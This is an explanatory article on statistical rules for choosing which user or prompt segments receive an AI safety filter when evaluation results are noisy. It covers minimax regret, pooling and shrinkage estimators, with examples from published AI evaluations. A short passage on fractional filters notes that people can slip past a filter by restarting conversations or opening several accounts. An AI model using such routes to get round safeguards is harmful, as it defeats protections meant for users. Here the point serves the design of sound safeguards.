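# Deciding which user or prompt segments should receive an AI safety mitigation when evaluation results are noisy

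## The decision and what counts as a mistake

A safety mitigation is a change to an AI system meant to reduce harm, such as a filter on requests, a policy of refusing certain topics, or an extra check before an answer goes out. Most mitigations also make the system somewhat less useful, because they catch harmless requests along with harmful ones. A developer can divide its users or their prompts into segments, which are groups it defines in advance, and apply the mitigation to only some of them.

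To decide where to switch on the mitigation, the developer can test it in each segment and compare outcomes with and without it. But the results are noisy. A segment with few test conversations can show a benefit or a loss only because of which conversations happened to be in the test. Dividing the traffic more finely makes this worse, because each segment then has fewer conversations.

Economists have studied this problem for two decades under the name "treatment choice", where a treatment is anything a planner can give to some people and withhold from others. A planner who knew exactly how people respond would do best to use every characteristic it can observe. When the planner has only a sample, using every characteristic may not be best. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) worked out how large a sample must be before a planner can be sure that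 finer divisions beat coarser ones. Researchers have developed several approaches since then. The developer can judge each segment on its own result, make one decision for everybody from the average, pull each segment's result part of the way towards the average, or choose the procedure with the smallest worst-case loss. Most of the theory behind these approaches comes from econometrics and survey statistics, and the case for applying it to AI mitigations rests largely on argument.

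### Safeguards set by topic and by user group

AI companies already set safeguards by segment, varying them by topic and user while keeping the underlying model the same. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for misuse) covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. When a classifier flags possible misuse, a less capable Claude model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the company deliberately tuned the classifiers to be cautious. Claude Mythos 5, released the same day to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, is the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for biology researchers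 that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

Fable 5 started out with almost all biology queries blocked. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly go through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. In effect, Anthropic split one segment in two and withdrew the mitigation from the lower-risk part. It had started so broadly because of the possible harm from misuse, which it called potentially catastrophic, and because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

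The boundaries changed again with the next version. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that general users may look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them, and that vetted professionals can apply for looser safeguards through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Safeguards also differ by model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists dual-use biology as a trigger for Claude Opus 5.5 but not for the less capable Opus 5, so a result about a mitigation on one model may not hold for its successor.

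*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that OpenAI automatically applies stronger protections in areas such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content to people who state an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. The system uses signals like the age of the account and the times of day when someone is active. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds that OpenAI defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age, and that an adult placed there by mistake can restore full access with a selfie check. This policy deals with uncertainty about who belongs to the segment, whereas the question here is whether the protections do more good than harm for the people who do belong to it. OpenAI also relaxes safeguards for some users. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to vetted institutions,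 on the ground that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

None of these announcements and help pages gives a statistical rule for the choice, such as a threshold that an estimated effect must pass or an adjustment for sampling error. The companies may well have such rules internally, but the reasons they give in public are the severity of misuse, expert advice and, for teenagers, developmental science.

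### Net effect, estimate and standard error

The net effect of a mitigation in a segment, written θ, is its true effect there: harm avoided minus usefulness lost, expressed on the same scale. The segment is better off with the mitigation if θ is positive and without it if θ is negative.

A mitigation can affect harmful responses and refusals of benign requests quite differently from one segment to the next. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic compares the bare model with the same model under the standing instructions it receives on the consumer site claude.ai, which include safety instructions. Across all topics, these instructions raised the share of harmful single requests that got a harmless response from 96.65% to 99.20%, but also raised refusals of benign requests from 0.59% to 1.54%. For single requests about child safety, the harmless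 rate was 99.95% without the instructions and 99.89% with them, a gap well inside the reported margins, while refusals of benign requests roughly doubled, from 0.63% to 1.35%. Judged on those requests alone, the instructions look slightly worse than no instructions. But in longer conversations about child safety, the share of appropriate responses rose from 88% to 96% with the instructions, so a developer that counted both would probably conclude the opposite.

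These figures are not enough to calculate a net effect. The harm figures come from harmful requests and the refusal figures from benign ones, so a developer would also need to know how common each kind of request is in real traffic and how many needless refusals it considers as bad as one harmful answer. A decision that covers several segments also needs effects that can be added together, but Anthropic grades each category of long conversation against its own rubric and warns readers not to compare scores across categories.

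If the developer has such a scale, it can run a randomised test, applying the mitigation to some conversations in the segment and not to others. The difference between the two average outcomes is the estimate of θ, and its standard error, σ, is the typical size of the random error in that estimate. Ishihara and Kurisu (2024), in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, make the usual simplifying assumptions that each estimate follows a normal distribution centred on the true θ, that the errors in different segments are independent, and that σ is known. They defend the last assumption as an approximation for large samples, since in practice a developer has to estimate σ too.

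But segments of AI traffic will often be small. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) study evaluations that report an AI system's performance separately by task type or user segment, though not the choice of where to apply a mitigation. When an estimate uses only a segment's own labelled examples, its variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so halving σ takes four times as many labels. They also point out that the normal approximation is weakest in the smallest segments, where a developer would most like to rely on it. Precision can vary widely even within one document. In the Sonnet 5 card, the reported margin is 0.15 percentage points for the bare model's overall harmless rate and 10 points for its long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

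### An example with four segments

In an invented example, a developer has tested a stricter filter on four segments. It measures effects in points per 100 conversations, where one point is one harmful answer avoided or an amount of usefulness the developer values equally. A segment's share, p, is its fraction of all traffic.

| Segment | Share of traffic (p) | Estimated net effect | Standard error (σ) |
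|---|---|---|---|
| A, coding | 0.40 | +2.0 | 0.5 |
| B, health | 0.30 | +1.4 | 0.6 |
| C, fiction | 0.20 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| D, a language with little data | 0.10 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

The filter seems to help in coding and health. In fiction it seems to hinder slightly more than it protects. The estimate for the fourth segment, D, is worse still but very imprecise. Its standard error is four times as large as A's, so if single conversations vary about as much in D as in A, the developer had only a sixteenth as many test conversations in D.

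### Welfare and regret

A decision rule is a procedure, chosen before the results are in, that uses the estimates to decide whether each segment gets the mitigation. It makes sense to judge the rule as well as the decision it produces, because a bad rule can produce a good decision by chance on one set of results.

Decisions are judged by welfare, the average outcome over all traffic. Each segment contributes its share of traffic, p, times its outcome. That outcome is a baseline if the developer doesn't apply the mitigation there, and the baseline plus θ if the developer does. A developer who knew every θ would apply the mitigation to exactly the segments where θ is zero or more. A rule's regret is the average gap between its welfare and the welfare of that ideal choice, taken over all the estimates the test could have produced given the true effects.

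The baseline is the same whatever the developer does, so it drops out of the comparison, and what remains can be worked out one segment at a time. If θ is positive, the ideal is to apply the mitigation, and the developer loses θ whenever the rule leads it to hold back. If θ is negative, the ideal is to hold back, and the developer loses the absolute size of θ whenever the rule leads it to apply the mitigation. A right choice loses nothing. Written for all segments together, this is the regret formula that Ishihara and Kurisu use:

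Regret = sum over segments of p × |θ| × (probability of the wrong choice in that segment)

In this formula, the sign of θ alone determines which choice is right, and its size determines how much a wrong choice loses. Segments with true effects of +0.1 and +5 should both get the filter. Withholding it loses 0.1 points per 100 conversations in the first segment and 5 points per 100 in the second.

A larger true effect also makes a mistake less likely. Suppose the developer goes by the sign of segment D's own estimate, which has a standard error of 2.0. If the true effect is +0.1, the estimate comes out negative 48% of the time, but the contribution to regret is only 0.10 × 0.1 × 0.48, or about 0.005 points. If the true effect is +5, a mistake would matter much more, but it happens in only 0.6% of tests, so the contribution is about 0.003. The contribution is largest for effects in between,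 which are large enough to matter and small enough, relative to the noise, to miss. At +1.5, for example, the developer goes wrong 23% of the time and the contribution is 0.034.

A lost point adds the same amount to this form of regret whether the developer left out a useful filter or imposed a harmful one. A developer who thinks harm to users is worse than inconvenience has to reflect that in θ when scoring the two.

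### Where the simplest rules disagree

The most direct procedure is to apply the mitigation only in segments whose own estimate is zero or positive. Econometricians call this the conditional empirical success (CES) rule. In the example, it applies the filter to A and B but not to C and D. The pooling rule makes one decision for all segments from the plain average of their estimates. Here the average is (2.0 + 1.4 − 0.4 − 1.0) / 4 = +0.5, so the rule applies the filter everywhere. Weighting the segments by traffic gives +1.04 and the same decision.

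Both rules therefore put the filter on A and B, which together make up 70% of traffic and whose estimates are 4 and 2.3 standard errors above zero. They disagree about C and D. If the estimates are right, extending the filter to C and D would lose 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.18 points per 100 conversations across all traffic. But C's estimate is only 0.4 standard errors below zero and D's is 0.5, so neither is much evidence that the filter does harm there. The average is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.59, which is larger than the average. D has a tenth of the traffic but contributes 71% of the average's variance.

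We can compare the rules by computing each one's regret, in points per 100 conversations, under two different assumptions about the filter's true effects. Both assume an effect of +2.0 in A and +1.4 in B.

| True effects in C and D | Regret of the CES rule | Regret of the pooling rule |
|---|---|---|
| C +0.5, D +1.0 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| C −0.5, D −1.0 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The CES rule does equally well in both cases, because D's estimate is as likely to have the wrong sign when the true effect is +1.0 as when it is −1.0, and the same holds for C. Nearly all of the rule's regret comes from those two segments. The pooling rule does better when the filter helps everyone, because the strong results in A and B raise the average that decides for C and D too. When the filter harms C and D, pooling usually applies it to them anyway, which accounts for 0.16 of the 0.42 regret. The rest comes from the roughly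 one test in five in which the average is negative and the developer withholds the filter from A and B as well.

The table's numbers depend on the assumed effects, so they do not establish that the CES rule is better. The developer does not know which row it is in, and its estimates for C and D, −0.4 and −1.0, lie within one standard error of the true values in either row.

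## Deciding each segment on its own result

A developer that doesn't know a filter's true effects can still work out how much a rule would lose under the least favourable ones. Manski evaluated rules this way in 2004, and his approach gives the best argument for the CES rule. The developer can calculate an upper limit on the rule's regret from the precision of the test alone, however much the filter's effects vary between segments.

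Manski's planner wants to maximise total welfare across the population and learns from a classical randomised experiment. Outcomes lie within a known range, and one person's outcome doesn't depend on which treatment other people get. Manski puts no other limits on how people respond, so a treatment may help one group and harm another by any amount the range allows.

The advantage of looking at the worst effects is that the developer doesn't have to assign them probabilities. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, argues that averaging over possible states of the world is appealing only when a planner has a credible basis for the probabilities. A rule with small maximum regret is close to the best choice whatever the true effects are. Regret also takes into account how much worse each kind of mistake makes the outcome, whereas a conventional significance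 test caps the probability of one kind, usually at 5%.

### The worst case for one segment

With normally distributed errors, the ceiling takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the filter's true effect θ in a segment is positive. The CES rule then withholds the filter, and loses θ, with probability Φ(−θ/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. So

Regret within the segment = θ × Φ(−θ/σ)

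For a negative effect the formula is the same with the absolute size of θ. Now let x stand for θ/σ, the true effect counted in standard errors. The regret becomes σ × x × Φ(−x), and its slope in x is proportional to Φ(−x) − xφ(x), where φ is the normal density. The slope is zero at x ≈ 0.75. At that point the rule goes wrong with probability 0.226, and

Largest regret within the segment ≈ 0.75σ × 0.226 ≈ 0.17σ

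In segment D, where σ is 2.0, the expected loss is therefore largest when the true effect is about 1.5 points in either direction. The developer then makes the wrong choice 23% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.34 points per 100 conversations in D.

Because the segments' effects don't constrain one another, all four can take their least favourable values at once. The ceiling for the whole decision is therefore the sum of the segments' ceilings, each weighted by its share of traffic.

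| Segment | σ | Least favourable true effect | Largest regret within the segment | Share (p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, coding | 0.5 | ±0.38 | 0.085 | 0.40 | 0.034 |
| B, health | 0.6 | ±0.45 | 0.102 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| C, fiction | 1.0 | ±0.75 | 0.170 | 0.20 | 0.034 |
| D, a language with little data | 2.0 | ±1.50 | 0.340 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| All traffic | | | | | 0.133 |

D has a quarter of A's traffic but four times its standard error, so it adds just as much to the total. A developer that looked only at traffic would underrate D, because a segment's effect on the ceiling depends on the product of its share and its standard error.

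The CES rule's regret is at most about 0.133 points, whatever the true effects are, but the pooling rule's regret can grow without limit as the effects in different segments move further apart.

The ceiling applies to the procedure before the test, so it doesn't depend on the estimates. It would still be 0.133 if D's result had been −10 instead of −1.0. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of this literature, stresses that such a guarantee covers the method used to reach a recommendation, not the particular recommendation. So 0.34 is not the expected loss from withholding the filter in D given its result. To estimate that loss, the developer would need some view of which effects were likely before the test.

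### How large the samples must be

Manski's bound needs only the range of the outcomes, not the normal approximation. Suppose a segment has n test conversations with the filter and n without, and let M be the distance between the best and worst possible outcome. An inequality due to Hoeffding limits how far an average of bounded outcomes is likely to stray from its true value. It implies that the estimate has the wrong sign with probability at most exp(−nθ²/M²). Multiplying by θ and looking for the least favourable effect, as before, gives θ = M/√(2n) and

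Largest regret within the segment ≤ (2e)^(−1/2) × M/√n ≈ 0.43 × M/√n

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives this formula as the two-treatment case of a bound that extends Manski's finding to any number of treatments.

The bound is safe but loose. Suppose that about 5% of conversations in D go badly and the rest go well. A standard error of 2.0 then corresponds to roughly 240 test conversations with the filter and 240 without. With M equal to 100 points per 100 conversations, the bound is 2.8 points, compared with the 0.34 derived above. Much of the gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how rare bad conversations are. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* reports that in a medical problem, too, the exact maximum regret is sometimes much smaller than a bound of this type.

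A developer can also choose a tolerable regret and calculate the sample size that guarantees it. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, call a rule ε-optimal if its expected welfare is within ε of the best choice in every possible state of the world. They suggest setting ε to the smallest difference between treatments that matters in practice, which medical researchers often have to specify already. One hypertension study they cite set this difference at 15 percentage points in the share of patients reaching a blood pressure target. If a developer tolerates a regret of one point per 100 conversations, the bound requires about 1,840 test conversations with the filter and as many without, in each segment. A normal approximation, using the least favourable rate of bad conversations (one half), reduces each number to about 145.

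These calculations show when the CES rule does well in absolute terms. To compare finer divisions with coarser ones, Manski derived a "sufficiency boundary", a sample size above which the finer rule is certain to have the smaller maximum regret. Opocher explains that, in general, one rule is preferable to another by this criterion if the upper bound on its maximum regret is below the lower bound on the other's.

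Suppose two segments are the same size, and the filter could help by M in one and harm by M in the other. A single decision for both then loses M/2, however much data the developer collects, because half the traffic always gets the wrong treatment. The CES rule's regret is at most 0.43 × M/√n, which is below M/2 even with one test conversation per arm in each segment. If one segment has only a tenth of the traffic, a single decision can limit the loss to 0.1 × M, and the CES rule needs 19 conversations per arm in each segment to bring its bound below that.

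These samples are very small, and Manski concluded from his numerical work that researchers were too cautious about using such characteristics to choose treatments. But the samples can be this small only if the developer treats as possible a filter that improves every conversation in one segment and worsens every conversation in the other. A developer that rules this out needs more data before it can be certain that deciding each segment separately is better.

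Splitting traffic into more segments also makes each segment's result noisier. If a developer divides a fixed number of test conversations equally among K segments, each segment's standard error is √K times that of the undivided traffic. The ceiling rises by the same factor, so going from four segments to sixteen doubles it.

Worst-case regret also grows this way under every other rule if any combination of segments might be the right one to filter. The lecture slides *Treatment choice with many covariate values* by Tetenov (2017) include a lower bound on worst-case regret for any rule. The bound is proportional to √(v/n), where n is now the total sample and v measures how complex the permitted rules are. When the developer may filter any subset of K segments, v equals K.

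### Why the results in A and B do not count in D

The CES rule ignores the results from A and B when deciding about D. Most people would probably want to use them. The filter clearly helps in A and B, which the developer measured well, and this seems to make it more likely to help in D, which was measured badly. But without limits on how segments differ, no rule can use those results to achieve a lower ceiling.

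By computing regret exactly instead of bounding it, Stoye (2009) proved in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* that the minimax-regret rule treats each group completely separately if the planner assumes nothing in advance about how outcomes in one group relate to outcomes in another. In an earlier conference paper, *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (2007), Stoye called the lack of inference across groups the surprising aspect of the result.

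His proofs treat the problem as a game in which the developer picks a rule and an imagined opponent picks the true effects to maximize regret. In the four-segment example, the opponent can toss a fair coin for each segment to set its effect to +0.75σ or −0.75σ. The tosses are independent, so learning that the filter helps in A gives the developer no information about D. The developer's best reply is the CES rule, which goes by the sign of each segment's own estimate, and its average regret is 0.133. Any other rule has at least that much average regret against this opponent, so its maximum regret must also be at least 0.133.

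The argument depends on the opponent being free to toss a separate coin for each segment. Few developers believe that a filter's effect in one language is unrelated to its effect in another, since the same classifier runs in both and often makes the same kinds of errors. *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) considers bounds on how much a characteristic can change outcomes. Without some such assumption, borrowing results from A and B protects D only when the segments happen to be alike.

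Stoye's exact rules also differ from comparisons of averages in small samples. Suppose a coin toss assigns each test conversation, and by chance 10 get the filter and 2 don't. Seven of the filtered conversations and both unfiltered ones go well. The success rates are 70% and 100%, so someone comparing averages would withhold the filter. Under Stoye's rule, successes with the filter and failures without it count in favour of the filter, while failures with it and successes without it count against. That gives 7 for and 5 against, so the filter is applied. When the two arms are the same size, both methods give the same decision, except that Stoye's rule uses a coin toss if the averages are equal.

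### Very small segments

When a segment has very little data, the CES rule is little better than a coin toss. Suppose the developer splits off a segment so small that its standard error is 20 points, and the filter's true effect there is +1. The estimate then has the right sign 52% of the time. A developer that switched the filter on based on the results in A and B would be right every time.

The ceiling for that segment is still 0.17σ, or 3.4 points, but the filter would have to help or harm by 15 points to reach it. The estimates in A and B are +2.0 and +1.4. Opocher notes that critics of minimax reasoning often object that its worst cases are implausible. The objection has merit for tiny segments, because a rule that guards against a 15-point effect is less accurate for the effects of one or two points that a developer would expect.

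One such segment has little traffic, so mistakes in it have little effect overall. This is the usual defence, but it doesn't hold for thousands of tiny segments taken together.

A developer that crosses 50 languages with 20 topics and 3 types of account has 3,000 segments. If the segments are equal in size, the CES rule's ceiling is about 55 times the ceiling for a single decision about all traffic based on the same test. Stoye found that as the number of groups grows, the minimax-regret rule eventually stops using the data. In the extreme case, where a characteristic varies continuously and practically no two people share a value, he found that worst-case regret doesn't fall as the sample grows.

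Tetenov objects that this extreme result uses an unreasonable benchmark. It compares the planner with someone who could carry out arbitrarily complex rules, whereas real policies have to be understandable and often face capacity limits. He and Kitagawa instead compare a rule with the best one in a restricted class, such as rules that treat everyone above a cut-off. The objection has little force with four named segments, because there are only 16 possible policies and a developer could carry out any of them. With 3,000 segments, the objection is a good reason to consider fewer and simpler policies.

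### Decisions that turn on a single outcome

The CES rule switches abruptly when the estimated effect crosses zero. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, imagine a trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, scored +1 and −1, where doing nothing scores zero. The rule would treat the whole population, but if one success had been a failure, it would treat nobody.

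In that trial the abruptness is fairly harmless. The standard error of the average is about 0.07, so the true effect is probably close to zero and either decision loses little. In D, however, an estimate near zero is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. With about 240 conversations per arm, one more bad conversation without the filter raises D's estimate by roughly 0.4 points, so three would change an estimate of −1.0 to a small positive number and switch the filter on. If the true effect in D is −1.0, two independent tests of this size would lead to opposite decisions 43% of the time.

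Kitagawa and colleagues object more broadly that average regret doesn't show how much the loss varies. In their example, a planner sees a single observation with a true mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and doing nothing yields zero. If the planner acts only if the observation is positive, the average regret is 0.16, which comes from an 84% chance of losing nothing and a 16% chance of losing 1.

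One proposal is to minimise the average of squared regret, which penalises large losses more heavily. The best rules are then fractional, meaning they treat only part of the population when the evidence is weak. In the trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, the squared-regret rule treats 54% of people, falling to 46% if one outcome changes. In the single-observation example, it reduces the chance of losing more than 0.95 from 16% to 1.4%, but raises average regret from 0.16 to 0.21.

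Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a developer minds an occasional large loss. Deciding four segments separately already spreads the risk somewhat, which a single decision for all traffic cannot do. If all four true effects are at their least favourable values, the CES rule gets every segment right in about 36% of tests and every segment wrong in only 0.3%.

People can also get around a fractional filter by trying again. A logistic curve that matches Kitagawa and colleagues' figures would apply the filter to roughly a quarter of conversations in C and D, so someone looking for a harmful answer could start another conversation. Assigning the filter by account would make this harder, except for people who can open several accounts.

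Even the fractional rule decides each segment separately. Kitagawa and colleagues extend it to groups with different characteristics by applying it within each group, so the fraction of D's traffic that gets the filter still depends only on D's own result.

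## Shrinking segment estimates towards a pooled value

A developer that expects the filter to have related effects across its traffic can let the strong results in A and B influence the decision in D. The pooling rule treats all four estimates as measurements of one common effect, which gives those results full influence. Shrinkage gives them partial influence by replacing each segment's estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and a pooled value.

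### Full pooling

Pooling works best for a filter that does about equally well in every segment. The four estimates then measure the same effect, and averaging them cancels some of the noise, though how much depends on the weights. The plain average has a standard error of 0.59, which is larger than that of A's estimate alone. Weighting each estimate by its precision, 1/σ², gives the smallest standard error of any weighted average. The precision-weighted average is +1.40, with a standard error of 0.35, and A and B together have 84% of the weight.

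If the true effect is +0.5 in all four segments, the CES rule has a regret of 0.11 points per 100 conversations, compared with 0.10 for the plain average and 0.04 for the precision-weighted average.

With a single policy, the developer also has only one setting to test and explain, and doesn't need a system to assign conversations to segments. Someone looking for a harmful answer can't avoid the filter by pretending to belong to an unfiltered segment.

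*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) places estimates on a scale between two extremes. Giving every group the same pooled value keeps variance low but may produce a large bias when effects differ between groups, while estimating each group separately has no bias but a lot of variance. Expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, and it is typically smallest between the two extremes.

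### The James-Stein result

Statisticians have known since the 1950s that a point in between can beat separate estimates. Charles Stein proved it in 1956 for three or more averages with equal, normally distributed errors, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a formula. Pulling all the estimates towards a fixed point lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true averages are. Pulling them towards their own average takes at least four estimates, and the formula becomes

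New estimate = average + c × (estimate − average)

c = 1 − (m − 3) × σ² / (sum of the squared distances of the estimates from their average)

where m is the number of segments and c is set to zero if it would be negative. The formula works because noise spreads estimates out. Segments with identical true effects would still produce different estimates, so the observed spread overstates the true one, and c corrects for the excess. When the estimates lie far apart relative to σ, c is close to one and little changes.

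The James-Stein improvement doesn't require the averages to be related. This is consistent with Stoye's proof that, without limits on how segments differ, no rule can use the results in A and B to lower the maximum regret. The improvement approaches zero as the true averages move apart, so the worst case stays the same. The improvement is also in the total error across segments, and the error in a particular segment can go up.

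Segments with unequal standard errors need an adjusted formula. Herlihy and colleagues use one that shrinks estimates towards the precision-weighted average and measures each estimate's distance from that average in standard errors. In the example, c is 1 − 1/6.12, or about 0.84. C moves from −0.4 to −0.1 and D from −1.0 to −0.6, so the developer still withholds the filter from both. Every segment moves 16% of the way to the average, although D's estimate is far less reliable than A's.

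### Different weights for different segments

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot addressed this problem in 1979, when they needed income estimates for small places where the census had sampled few people. Their model keeps the normal errors used so far and also assumes that the true effects vary around a pooled value with standard deviation τ, the between-segment spread.

Suppose the developer puts weight w on a segment's own estimate and 1 − w on the pooled value. Sampling noise then contributes w²σ² to the expected squared error, and the segment's real difference from the pooled value contributes (1 − w)²τ². The sum is smallest when

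w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

and the expected squared error is then wσ² instead of σ². A precisely measured segment keeps most of its own estimate, while a noisy one moves most of the way to the pooled value.

The pooled value is another weighted average. An estimate can differ from it because of sampling error or a real difference, so each segment gets a weight of 1/(τ² + σ²). In the example, the pooled value is +1.00 if τ is 1 and +0.74 if τ is 2. Empirical Bayes methods estimate τ from the results themselves, which is difficult with only four segments, so the table assumes these two values.

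| Segment | Own estimate | Weight on it, τ = 1 | Shrunk estimate, τ = 1 | Weight on it, τ = 2 | Shrunk estimate, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, coding | +2.0 | 0.80 | +1.80 | 0.94 | +1.93 |
| B, health | +1.4 | 0.74 | +1.29 | 0.92 | +1.35 |
| C, fiction | −0.4 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.80 | −0.17 |
| D, a language with little data | −1.0 | 0.20 | +0.60 | 0.50 | −0.13 |

With τ = 1 the developer applies the filter everywhere, and with τ = 2 only in A and B. C's shrunken estimate changes sign at a τ of about 1.46, and D's at about 1.77. Between those values the developer applies the filter in D but not in C, even though D's own estimate is lower, because C's −0.4 is based on more evidence than D's −1.0.

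The model also gives the expected loss from each choice after the results are in, which the CES rule's ceiling could not. With τ = 1, and allowing for uncertainty in the pooled value, the filter has about a 72% probability of helping in D. The expected loss is 0.18 points per 100 conversations in D if the developer applies the filter and 0.78 if it withholds it. With τ = 2, the probability is 47% and the expected losses are 0.67 and 0.55. The better choice is then to withhold the filter, but applying it would increase the expected loss by only 0.12 points.

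### Why extreme estimates exaggerate

D's estimate is noisy enough to justify a move as large as the one from −1.0 to +0.6. With τ = 1, true effects have a standard deviation of 1.0, while estimates as noisy as D's have a standard deviation of 2.2. When such an estimate is two points below the pooled value, the true effect is on average only 0.4 points below the pooled value.

The original estimates are still unbiased, meaning that repeated tests of one segment would be right on average. The exaggeration comes from selecting the highest and lowest results, which tend to be the ones where a large error happened to make the estimate more extreme. Shrinkage moves each estimate back towards the pooled value by the amount that error probably contributed.

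Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, tested shrinkage on 226 Facebook experiments. Each experiment changed the order of News Feed stories for some users and measured the change in posts per person. They used half of each experiment's data to predict the result in the other half. James-Stein shrinkage estimates had a 32% lower mean squared prediction error than the original estimates. Every experiment included at least ten million people, but the effects were so small that sampling error still mattered.

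### Results from AI evaluations

Several groups of researchers have used shrinkage to estimate how well an AI system performs in each subgroup, but not how much a mitigation changes that performance.

Herlihy and colleagues tested a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They divided samples of 5,000 hospital admissions into 32 groups by race, age and gender, and nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 cases. James-Stein, empirical Bayes and their own regression method were about equally accurate. All three were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for the small groups.

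Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, studied four small language models on sets of questions divided by topic. They drew 1,000 samples from each set and compared the estimates with the accuracy on all its questions. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error of empirical Bayes was on average 30% lower than that of separate estimates for each topic. The gain shrinks as topics get more data, and the typical reduction fell from 19% with 10 questions per topic to 14% with 50. On one set of free-text tasks, where separate estimates were already very precise, empirical Bayes had a 60% larger error, though both errors were tiny.

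The pooled value in that study was a prediction for each topic, based on features such as the model's confidence in its answers. In *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, Li and Ignatiadis (2025) also use outside information, applying a predictive model to make each estimate more precise before shrinking it with a weight of the same form as Fay and Herriot's.

Kawano and colleagues measured how much each of these ingredients contributes. They took 9,324 benchmark questions on which phi-4, a Microsoft language model, had already been graded, so its true accuracy on each of 34 task types was known. They pretended to have grades for only a tenth of the questions, about 27 per task type, and repeated this with 100 different samples. Their main outside information was each question's difficulty, measured by the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly. The table shows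 the effect of adding the ingredients one at a time.

| Method | Typical error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate estimate for each task type | 0.082 |
| Shrinkage towards a common value | 0.080 |
| Also correcting each estimate for the difficulty of the sampled questions | 0.072 |
| Also shrinking towards a value predicted from the task type's average difficulty | 0.061 |
| Also using the grouping of task types into five benchmarks | 0.059 |

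Shrinkage on its own had very little effect, probably because phi-4's accuracy varies so widely between task types that each type's own estimate gets nearly all the weight.

If the sampled questions in a task type happened to be easier than the rest, phi-4's score on them was too high, and correcting for difficulty lowered it. Difficulty also gave each task type its own value to shrink towards, which reduced the error more than any other step. The last step, which the researchers call taxonomy smoothing, uses more information from task types in the same benchmark than from others.

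Poor outside information can make the estimates worse. When the researchers replaced difficulty with the answers of a single earlier model specialised in mathematics, the basic form of the correction raised the error to 0.106. A version that adjusts the size of the correction to the data avoided this, and the full method still achieved an error of 0.072. In this case, the taxonomy accounted for about a third of the improvement, partly because it made up for the mathematics model's uneven performance across benchmarks.

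For a safety filter, outside information could be an automated grader's scores for every test conversation, or the results of an earlier version of the filter. This information could easily reverse the decision about D. In this version of the model, τ is the spread of the true effects around their predictions. With τ = 1, D's shrunk estimate is positive only if the value it moves towards is above +0.25. If earlier filters had worked badly in languages with little data, a regression might predict −0.5 for D instead of +1.00, and D's shrunk estimate would be −0.6.

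Pooling might help more in estimating a filter's effects than it did in estimating phi-4's accuracy, because a filter can change a model's behaviour by a similar amount on two tasks even when the model is far better at one of them. Shrinkage helped considerably in the Facebook experiments, which measured effects, but those were the effects of different changes on the same kind of user. None of these studies estimated one mitigation's effect in several segments of AI traffic.

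### Checking a method without knowing the truth

A developer needs a way to compare these versions. Standard errors are enough for comparing unbiased estimates, but shrinkage deliberately introduces bias, which the developer can't measure without knowing the true effects.

Kawano and colleagues developed a form of cross-validation for this purpose. They randomly split each segment's graded examples into parts (five in their main application). They calculate an estimate from all but one part and compare it with the direct estimate from the part left out. They repeat this for each part and average the squared differences.

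That average is a misleading measure of error. The direct estimate from a single part is very noisy, and its noise adds to every method's score. The parts also come from the same sample, so if that sample happens to be too favourable, all the comparisons are too, and a method that follows the sample closely looks better than it is.

A correction for the first problem already existed. For the second, the researchers derived a further adjustment:

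Final score = partly corrected score − d + 2 × Cov

Here d is the variance of the direct estimate from the full sample, and Cov is the covariance between that estimate and the one the developer is checking. If the developer is checking the direct estimate itself, Cov equals d, so the adjustment adds d to a score that was too low by d. If the developer is checking a guess that uses none of the graded examples, Cov is zero, and the adjustment subtracts d from a score that was too high.

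They tested the score on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. They treated the 68,371 ratings as the traffic of a single service, defined 63 segments by model and conversation type, and sampled a tenth of the ratings, or about 108 per segment. In their first sample, the score ranked seven candidate methods in the correct order.

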